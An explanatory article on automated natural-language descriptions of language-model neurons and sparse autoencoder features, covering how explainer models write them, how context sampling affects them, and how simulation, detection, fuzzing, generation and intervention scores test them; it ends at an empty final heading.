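# Automated descriptions of neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and their use as ground truth

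## Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and the text that activates them

Automated feature description is a technique for studying a language model by having a second language model describe its many internal units. Each unit is active on some text and inactive on the rest. The second model reads passages on which one unit is active and writes a sentence about what they have in common, such as "terms from mathematics". Researchers at OpenAI brought the technique to language models in 2023, and public databases now hold tens of millions of these descriptions. People read them to explore a model. Researchers also use them as correct answers when training other models to describe a unit from its internal vector alone, which requires much better descriptions than exploration does.

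### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the standard design, in which every layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP block works on each token separately. The vectors that pass from one layer to the next form the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers. After a few layers, the vector at the token "integral" also reflects the earlier words, so it can differ between a calculus lecture and a sentence about an integral part of the team.

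Neurons sit inside the MLP block. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the block as

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\,W_1)\,W_2$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the output vector of attention. The matrix $W_1$ maps it to a wider vector, typically four times as wide, the nonlinear function $\mathrm{act}$ is applied to each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original width. A neuron is one entry of the wider vector, together with the column of $W_1$ that produces it. Its activation at a token is a single number, and the neuron counts as active when that number is positive. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons, according to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*.

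Most neurons respond to more than one thing, so a list of what each responds to would not be a fair inventory of the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are present at once. For example, a passage rarely contains both Arabic and Korean, so the two scripts can share neurons with little interference.

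Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to avoid the problem by building models with cleaner neurons. They gave up because training favors a lower loss, and a neuron that mixes situations can achieve one. For example, suppose a model has one on/off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The remaining option was to untangle the activations of a finished model.

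### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on vectors collected from the first, which they leave unchanged. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, an encoder and a decoder do this in two steps:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

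The input $\mathbf{h}$ has $d$ numbers and $\mathbf{z}$ has $m$, with $m$ much larger than $d$. In the simplest version, $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that token. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ when it is active.

Suppose that at the token "integral" only three features are active, numbers 7, 40 and 912. The reconstruction is then

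$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + 6.0\,\mathbf{w}_7 + 2.5\,\mathbf{w}_{40} + 1.1\,\mathbf{w}_{912}$$

Feature 7 might have an activation of 5.2 at "derivative", 3.8 at "algebra" and zero at "kitchen". The activation changes from token to token, but the direction $\mathbf{w}_7$ is fixed once training ends. So we can look for the meaning of feature 7 both in the text on which its activation is high and in the vector $\mathbf{w}_7$ itself.

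Training balances accuracy against the number of features in use. In its classic form it minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so drives most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero. Without such a constraint, as *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* points out, a network this wide could simply copy its input. The penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to be large. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping only the $k$ largest activations and setting the others to zero. Fewer than 60 features were active at a time in the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) examined in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

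Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main run and into 131,072 in their largest. Widely used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models have 16,384 features. Li and colleagues used SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with about 131,000 features at each layer, and Meng and colleagues worked with dictionaries of 262,144. Dictionary size affects what a feature means. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, three features covered technical writing. Larger dictionaries had separate features for machine learning, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory. A description such as "mathematics" could be exactly right for a feature in a small dictionary but too broad for each of the features that replace it in a larger one.

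SAE features can be very specific. One that Bricken and colleagues studied tracks Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of all the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron whose activity best matches this feature responds to a mix of non-English languages. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens where the feature is strongly active, but only 25% where it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues suspect that some polysemanticity remains at these low activations, which a reader who looks only at the strongest examples would miss.

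### The task

An activating context is a short passage containing a token on which a feature is active. "Feature" covers both neurons and SAE features where the difference does not matter. Someone who sees feature 7 active in "the integral of a smooth function", "take the derivative at zero" and "a first course in algebra" will infer "mathematics". Li and colleagues frame the task of describing a feature as asking which inputs activate a direction in the model. If those inputs are Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a suitable description is "city names".

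A feature assigns a number $a(x,t)$ to every token $t$ of every text $x$. A description should let a reader who has never seen the feature tell where that number is above zero in a new text. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a description as a binary classifier that should separate activating from non-activating contexts. "Mathematics" fails this test if feature 7 is inactive on "triangle" and "theorem", because the description is then too broad, or if the feature is active on "an integral part of the team". The three contexts above cannot rule out either possibility.

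The same doubts apply to real features. Neuronpedia, a public site that stores features with their activating contexts and descriptions, has one from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B that is active on 0.055% of tokens and promotes the output word "integral" most strongly. Its machine-written description covers integrals but also "the importance of integration in various contexts", which suggests that the feature activates on the word outside mathematics too. Neuronpedia lists three descriptions for a second feature, which promotes "dx", "dt" and "dz". Two refer to integrals in general, and the third, "calculus differentials and variables", fits those tokens better. Another feature, from Gemma 2 9B, has a description about calculus or algebra, but Neuronpedia records it as active on 9.5% of tokens in a general text collection. Calculus and algebra surely don't make up that much of ordinary text,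 so the description almost certainly leaves out most of what activates the feature.

People can describe a handful of features by eye. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the researchers identified a "structured-mathematics" feature from its strongest tokens, which included "matrix", "rows" and "theta". They were less sure of a second feature, which mixed words like "formula" and "remember" with common function words. But careful checking is slow. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, one of them scored samples from 162 features and neurons, while the main dictionary alone had 4,096 features. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so 131,072 features per layer would make more than four million. At a minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 35 years to check them, and the work would have to be repeated for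 a newly trained SAE.

### From image regions to Neuronpedia

Machine-written descriptions began with vision networks. Earlier methods matched each unit to an entry in a fixed list of concepts, and so could not find anything that was missing from the list. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used free text instead. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks they collected the 15 images that activated the unit most, marked the active regions, and asked three people what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit with image regions $E$, their system looks for the description $d$ that maximizes

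$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term rewards a description that fits the regions, and the second penalizes one that people might give to almost any unit, such as "objects". One of the paper's examples is a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, a distinction that a list of single concepts would miss.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They did not need a purpose-built captioner, because GPT-4 could read the activating contexts and write the descriptions. OpenAI called the results imperfect and released them for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude describe SAE features in much the same way. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had independently turned to SAEs, also in response to polysemantic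 neurons, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and for a time ran it as a game in which players competed to describe them. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he dropped the game and began hosting other researchers' SAEs. By March 2025 the site held over 60 million features and similar vectors, and over 50 million descriptions. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now also lists 8.6 million neurons from ten models.

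A typical page shows a feature's strongest activating contexts, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and one or more descriptions. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for many features after reading their top activations. Visitors can vote on a description, add their own, or type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature. The launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, explains that visitors can test sentences because the strongest examples can mislead.

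### Reading aid and label

Most people use these descriptions as a reading aid. Google's PAIR research group attached them to a map of 16,384 Gemma features so that visitors could see which subjects cluster together. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) uses them in a closer analysis of which features are active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". One active feature had a description about physical action or exertion, which did not fit. Its top activating contexts suggested verbs that take a body part as an argument. The partly wrong description did little harm because the contexts were available to check.

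Other researchers use the description as a label, a reference answer for training or testing. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe a feature from its vector, using what they call ground-truth explanations from Neuronpedia. This training raises the probability of the label's exact words given the vector, and it includes no activating contexts against which the label could be checked. If the feature for body-part verbs had been in the training set, the model would have learned to answer with its label, "physical exertion". Meng and colleagues also train on Neuronpedia descriptions, but they filter them first and warn that descriptions inferred from examples are not established ground truth. If the test labels come from the same source, a model that repeats their mistakes scores higher than one that describes the feature correctly.

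## From activating contexts to a written description

The language model that writes a feature's description, called the explainer, receives only a small sample of the passages that activate the feature. The researchers who set up the procedure decide how to select this sample.

### The steps of the pipeline

Paulo and colleagues released their version as open-source software and measured the effect of changing individual steps. They use 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of text for training language models, and split them into pieces of 256 tokens. The model processes each piece, the SAE encodes the vector at every token, and the software stores every activation above zero. For each feature, it picks 40 activating contexts from different levels of activation. Each context is 32 tokens long, and the active token can be anywhere in it.

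The explainer receives each context as text with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of those tokens and their activations. One sample context in the prompt reads "and he was <<over the moon>> to find", with the values 5, 6 and 9 for the three marked words. The instructions are to write a short description of what the marked text has in common, ignore uninformative examples, give one answer instead of a list of possible ones, and leave the brackets out of the description. In a worked example, the description for "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

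The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, puts the description on a labeled last line so that the software can extract it and save it with the feature. Paulo and colleagues worked with Neuronpedia to release their descriptions for several Gemma and Llama SAEs. They put the cost of writing them at $200 per million features.

### Features that the corpus misses

A feature can only get a description if something in the corpus activates it. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 30% of a layer's features fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. The explainer therefore has no activating examples for about 20,000 features per layer.

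Part of the problem was the length of the pieces. When Paulo and colleagues used contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of features never fired, presumably because some features need more preceding text than a 256-token piece can hold. The choice of corpus mattered even more. On the uncopyrighted part of the Pile, another public collection that is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of features never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times, even with 256-token pieces. A smaller SAE for the same model, with 16,000 features, did better on RedPajama, with about 10% of its features firing fewer than 200 times. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its own training data.

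Researchers can also run more text through the model. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 billion tokens, 150 times as many, for SAEs with just over a million features at each of three layers of a Qwen model. Every feature fired at least once. But the text came from the same mix as the SAEs' training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from using more text.

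Another option is to generate the text. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write passages that activate a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B. For about 30% of the 512 SAE features they tested, the best of eight generated passages activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text. A feature's "top activating contexts" are therefore only the strongest in the corpus that was searched. But the generator could not activate 6.5% of the features in any of 64 attempts. It failed mostly on features that rarely activate on ordinary text, for which a corpus search also finds the fewest examples.

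### Strongest contexts or a sample

Once a feature has enough contexts, someone has to decide which ones the explainer sees. The obvious choice is the strongest. Suppose an SAE feature responds to lateness of any kind, and a search of the corpus finds the following contexts:

| Activation | Context |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | our flight was **delayed** by fog |
| 9.1 | all departures **delayed** until noon |
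| 8.8 | the plane left three hours **late** |
| 4.6 | a fee for **late** payment |
| 4.1 | they **postponed** the wedding |
| 1.3 | an **overdue** library book |
| 0.9 | **still** waiting for a reply |

An explainer given only the top three contexts will probably write "flight delays". This description fits all three, but a reader who relies on it will expect the feature to be inactive on the postponed wedding. An explainer given contexts from every activation level can write "lateness or postponement", which covers the whole table. But if the sample contains mostly weak contexts, including a few stray ones such as "by then" and "soon", the explainer might write "words about time", which would wrongly include "we meet at noon on Tuesdays".

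Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest contexts can be too narrow, and those based on sampled contexts too vague. Given the strongest contexts of one feature, the explainer described it as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Sampled contexts showed that the feature also fires on "buff" and on the name "Buffy". Another model then used each description to predict which contexts activate the feature, and was right 74% of the time with the description from the strongest contexts and 93% with the one from sampled contexts. For a feature about food, the strongest contexts worked better. They led to a description about food, eating and leftovers, which was 89% accurate. Sampled contexts led to a vague description about prepositions, articles and possession, which was 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

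On average, sampling did slightly better than using the strongest contexts. Descriptions written from the strongest contexts were better at excluding text on which the feature is inactive, but they missed more of the activating contexts as the activation got weaker. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on the strongest contexts alone would not show this loss.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues saw a larger effect of the same kind when they based descriptions on generated passages, which activate a feature strongly but resemble one another more than corpus text does. The explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote one description of each feature from 16 generated passages and another from corpus text. A scoring model recognized 71% of new activating contexts using the corpus-based descriptions but only 38% using the generation-based ones, though it also made fewer false alarms with the latter. The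 researchers attribute the gap to the generated passages' lack of variety. But the gap remained when they chose passages for variety instead of how strongly they activated the feature, so either the generator's whole output is too uniform or something else is missing from it. The new contexts also came from the corpus, which may have favored the corpus-based descriptions.

By late 2026 several groups were mixing contexts from different levels:

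- Zhuo and colleagues show the explainer the five strongest contexts and five random ones. They found that the strongest were often so alike that the explainer described their shared wording and missed the more general pattern.
- Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use up to ten of the strongest contexts plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, for a total of up to 30.
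- *DECODE* (2026) describes a setup with five contexts from each of four activation levels, all taken from Neuronpedia. It collects three independent descriptions of every feature, so that disagreements between them become visible.

Showing the explainer inactive text alongside active text should help prevent descriptions that are too broad. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, group documents by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate group for inactive ones, and draw ten across the groups. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 study of a medical model, uses 50 samples per feature, half of them inactive and half from the top tenth of activations. Inactive text only helps if it closely resembles the text that activates the feature. An inactive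 example such as "We meet at noon on Tuesdays" would steer an explainer away from "words about time", but a random passage about gardening would not.

### Format, quantity and choice of explainer

Paulo and colleagues tested most of their other choices on a little over 500 features of the large Gemma SAE. The table gives median accuracies on two tests. In detection, a model reads the description and decides whether a whole context activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both.

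| Choice | Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts | Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Number of contexts | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Activation values | Listed | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Left out | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning before the answer | Yes | 0.76 | 0.73 |
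| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | Human (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Control | Description of a random other feature | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Differences of 0.01 in this table probably mean little. With the standard settings, the middle half of the features score between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing, and a median of 500 such scores is uncertain by roughly 0.01. Three changes make a larger difference: using a 70B explainer instead of an 8B one, showing it a sample of contexts instead of the strongest ones, and showing it 40 contexts instead of 10. These effects are still small compared with the spread between features, and some features are hard to describe with any of the settings.

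The choice of corpus affects detection scores much less than it affected coverage. Features that fired often enough had a median detection score of 0.74 with contexts from RedPajama and 0.76 with contexts from the Pile.

**Window length.** Paulo and colleagues saw no significant change in the scores when they varied the length of the contexts, but they expect 32 tokens to be too few for features that depend on a longer passage. They kept the contexts short because longer ones would mean either fewer examples or a stronger and more expensive explainer. More recent work uses only somewhat longer windows. Zhuo and colleagues use 64 tokens, and Dugan and colleagues keep 20 tokens on each side of the most active one. Delisle and Tan show the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, and nothing after. Later tokens can't affect the activation, because these models process text from left to right,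 but they can still help an explainer work out what a passage is about.

**Marking.** Explainers seem to benefit more from readable text than from exact activations. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 each context as a list, with one token and its activation per line. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, suspected that this format is hard to read because the numbers break up the text. They kept the text whole, put double braces around the most active tokens, and got descriptions with higher scores. They always mark at least three tokens per context so that the explainer has some evidence to use. Dugan and colleagues instead mark every token whose activation is above 10% of the feature's highest. Paulo and colleagues also keep the text whole and list the activations after it, but omitting them lowers scores by at most 0.01.

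Paulo and colleagues found no clear gain from having the explainer work through the examples before it answers, and they dropped the step because it was slow. Choi and colleagues found that it made the scores worse. The radiology researchers got worse results from o3-mini, a reasoning model, than from GPT-4o, though they thought a better prompt might help. All of these tests used models from 2024 or early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would do.

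Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 70B and a human scored about the same in Paulo and colleagues' tests, so beyond a certain point a stronger explainer no longer raised these scores. But they had tuned their prompt on Llama, and think Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. Delisle and Tan had two open models, from Qwen and Mistral, write descriptions and test each other's. For the 100 features that matter most to GPT-2's predictions, the average score was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and 0.67 when Mistral did, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. For randomly chosen features, the averages were 0.75 with Qwen as the writer and 0.71 with Mistral. Changing the writer also changed the tester, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

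Delisle and Tan ask for a one-sentence description, Dugan and colleagues for at most 20 words, and Zhuo and colleagues for a phrase of two to six words. The prompt that Zhuo and colleagues wrote for GPT-5.5 also forbids vague wording such as "science-related" and requires a confidence rating of high, medium or low. Besides the contexts, GPT-5.5 receives the layer number and the output words that the feature promotes or suppresses. If these show no consistent pattern, it must answer "Uninterpretable", which lets anyone who trains on the descriptions leave those features out. Without this option, an explainer has to describe even the features it can't interpret.

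### Generating several candidates and keeping the best

An explainer may describe the same feature well on one attempt and badly on the next. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce therefore had their explainer write many descriptions of each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the one with the highest score. They drew contexts from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and used only those where the neuron's activation was strongest. Neurons in this model can take both large positive and large negative values, so each neuron gets a separate set of contexts and a separate description for each sign. One neuron, for example, is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on phrases such as "the east coast".

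For each set, the explainer writes several candidate descriptions, each from a different draw of 10 to 20 contexts. A simulator model then predicts the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the candidate's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. Scoring uses new contexts: the 20 strongest from a separate part of the corpus, and five random passages to penalize descriptions that are too broad. For one neuron, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

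Scoring dozens of candidates for every neuron would be too slow with a large general-purpose model as the simulator, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model to predict all the activations in a passage at once. Training it required accurate descriptions, which they did not yet have. They therefore trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to find the best candidate for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

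As the number of candidates grows, the average score of the best one rises quickly at first and then levels off. It follows a power law so closely that a curve fitted to the scores for 1 to 25 candidates also predicted those for up to 50. To get more out of each attempt, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each description of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned the same model to write the highest-scoring one directly. The best of 50 candidates from the fine-tuned model was as good as the best of 150 from the original. They used the fine-tuned model to produce the full set of descriptions, taking the best of 25 candidates each time. Finally, they fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on the highest-scoring descriptions for 8,000 neurons, and its descriptions scored slightly higher still.

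The descriptions also scored higher than those of a human expert, one of the researchers, averaging 0.61 against 0.55 on 100 neurons when tested on contexts that weren't used to select them. The researcher spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could see the simulator's score while revising. The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, so it may have given higher scores to their style. Choi and colleagues checked this with a Llama 70B model without that training, and the gap shrank, with averages of 0.38 and 0.34. The researcher also tried only about three descriptions per neuron, against 25 for the explainer. More attempts raise the best score, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

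The contexts used for scoring also bias the selection. If 20 of the 25 are the strongest available, "flight delays" can score higher than "lateness or postponement" in the example above, because nearly all the scoring contexts will be about flights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover the full range of a neuron's activity. They sometimes found that the behavior they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations.

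The full set cost $15,951 for the explainer and $5,174 for the simulator, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. That is about 230 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate per feature, mostly because each neuron needed 50 candidates, 25 for each sign. The explainer mostly processed examples, averaging about 2,200 input tokens for every 26 output tokens. SAE features are never negative, which would halve the price. Even so, describing the roughly four million SAE features of a model like Llama-3.1-8B would cost nearly $100,000, compared with less than $1,000 for one description each at Paulo and colleagues' rate.

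## Scoring a description by how well it predicts activation

Choi and colleagues scored each of 25 candidate descriptions and kept the best. Nearly all such scores measure how well another model, given only a text and the description, can predict the feature's activations on that text. Researchers already know these activations but hide them from the model.

### Simulation

The method that Choi and colleagues used is called simulation scoring. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the simulator's predictions $\hat a_t$, taken over the tokens of all test passages together:

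$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the true activations on a five-token passage are 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0, 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. The deviations from it are −2, −2, 6, 0, −2 and −2, −1, 7, −2, −2, so the numerator is 52 and the score is

$$r = \frac{52}{\sqrt{48 \times 62}} \approx 0.95$$

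The simulator missed a weak activation and predicted another that did not occur, but the score is high because it got the strong one right. If it had predicted the 9 one token too early (0, 9, 1, 0, 0), the score would have been −0.22. To score well, a simulator therefore has to predict which token the feature responds to, not just which topic. Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, so the simulator does not have to predict how strong the activations are in absolute terms.

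In OpenAI's implementation, the simulator predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10. The software averages the eleven possible values, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one, instead of taking the most likely value. If the simulator gives 70% to 8, 20% to 9 and 10% to 0, the predicted activation is 7.4. The software can collect these probabilities for a whole passage from one prompt or send a separate prompt for every token, which is much slower.

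### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023, using GPT-4 both to explain neurons and to simulate their activations. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues took 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data and showed GPT-4 the five that activated the neuron most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the score came from ten other excerpts, five with very strong activations and five random ones.

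This "top-and-random" mix was a compromise. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that neurons activate too rarely for a small random sample to be representative. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so no short description could cover everything they respond to. Scoring on the excerpts with the strongest activations at least tests whether the description fits the neuron's most prominent behavior.

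Even so, the scores were low. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about 0.3% of the total. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700, or 0.6%. In a sample of 400 neurons that Chen drew from the same release, the average score was 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 means that the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in activation. Scores were lower still in later layers and in larger models, and OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

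The neurons themselves were probably part of the problem. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that are easy to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So the procedure can produce high scores when a unit has a simple description. But the search selected directions for their scores, and the model may make little use of them.

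Correlation was itself a cheap substitute for another test, ablation scoring. In that test, researchers run the model with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions and measure how much its output probabilities change:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron held at its mean}}$$

The change is measured as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the divergence is 0.002 with the simulated activations and 0.010 with the mean, the score is 0.8. Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score, which takes more compute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing descriptions that it could use to simulate activations but people could not understand.

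*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether 18 metrics penalize a description that covers too little or too much. It recommends five of them, including correlation, but top-and-random sampling of excerpts fails the test.

### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is inactive on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero values. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no prediction therefore captures most of what matters, and it takes much less computation than predicting a number for every token. Their detection method judges whole passages. It uses 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The scoring model reads five passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each.

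Suppose a scorer recognizes 40 of 50 active passages and wrongly accepts 5 of 50 inactive ones. It is right on 80% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones, and the balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{40}{50} + \tfrac{45}{50}\right) = 0.85$$

A scorer that predicts activation for every passage gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the proportion of activating passages. The true positive and true negative rates are worth reporting separately, because a description that is too narrow lowers the true positive rate and one that is too broad lowers the true negative rate.

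In fuzzing, the scorer instead judges the marked tokens, and all of them must fit the description. One example in the prompt pairs a description about positions in American football with a passage about offensive line coaches in which "about" and "men" are marked. The correct answer is no, even though the passage is about football.

A description can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues give an example of a feature described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", followed by a remark about formal tone. The description scores 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer can tell that a marked "is" fits. On detection it scores 0.43, worse than guessing, because nearly every passage contains such a verb and the description does not specify which ones count. Another description, of a feature for URLs with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on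 simulation. The scorer can recognize a marked URL, but the simulator has to work out which parts of it activate the feature.

Fuzzing also depends on how researchers place the marks in the inactive passages. Using stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, Chen showed that a rule that only counts marks, without using the description, scored higher than the language models.

Embedding scoring is a version of detection that needs less compute. A small model turns the description and each passage into vectors, and the score measures whether active passages lie closer to the description than inactive ones do. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description makes an active passage easier for a language model to predict.

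### Writing new text from the description

In the generation test, a language model writes new text that fits the description, and researchers run the target model on it to see whether the feature activates. Atkinson and Feucht summarize a method called SASC, which scores the result as

$$\frac{\text{mean activation on written text} - \text{mean activation on unrelated text}}{\text{standard deviation of the activation}}$$

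If the averages are 4.0 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.3, the score is 3.

This test exposes vague or misdirected descriptions well. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Text written from that description did not activate the feature at all, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. But the test can't reveal what a description leaves out. If the feature that responds to lateness of any kind is described as "flight delays", every sentence a model writes about flight delays will activate it, and the description will get a perfect score. Detection would catch the omission, because a scorer using that description would wrongly reject the example about the postponed wedding.

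The choice of model that writes the test inputs can also affect the result, since one model may write more typical examples than another. MAIA, a system that describes units in vision models, reduces this problem by testing competing descriptions on a shared set of images. Its developers compared descriptions from three sources and had GPT-4 write 14 image prompts from each description. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 then chose from all 42 prompts the seven that should activate the unit most and the seven that should activate it least.

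### Changing the feature and reading the output

All these tests ask what activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that has no simple pattern in its input but makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6. For such features they propose intervention scoring. They let the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally and once while they change the feature's activation. A scoring model then estimates how probable the description $z$ is, given each continuation:

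$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid \text{changed continuation}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal continuation})\big]$$

If the log-probability of the description is −20 after the changed text and −23 after the original text, the score is 3, so the description is about 20 times as likely after the changed text. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat a few words endlessly, which is trivially easy to describe. Features are therefore compared only when their interventions shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

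SAE features scored higher than the features of an untrained SAE, and a feature's own description scored higher than a randomly assigned one. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their activating contexts have a clear effect on the output.

### Cost and agreement

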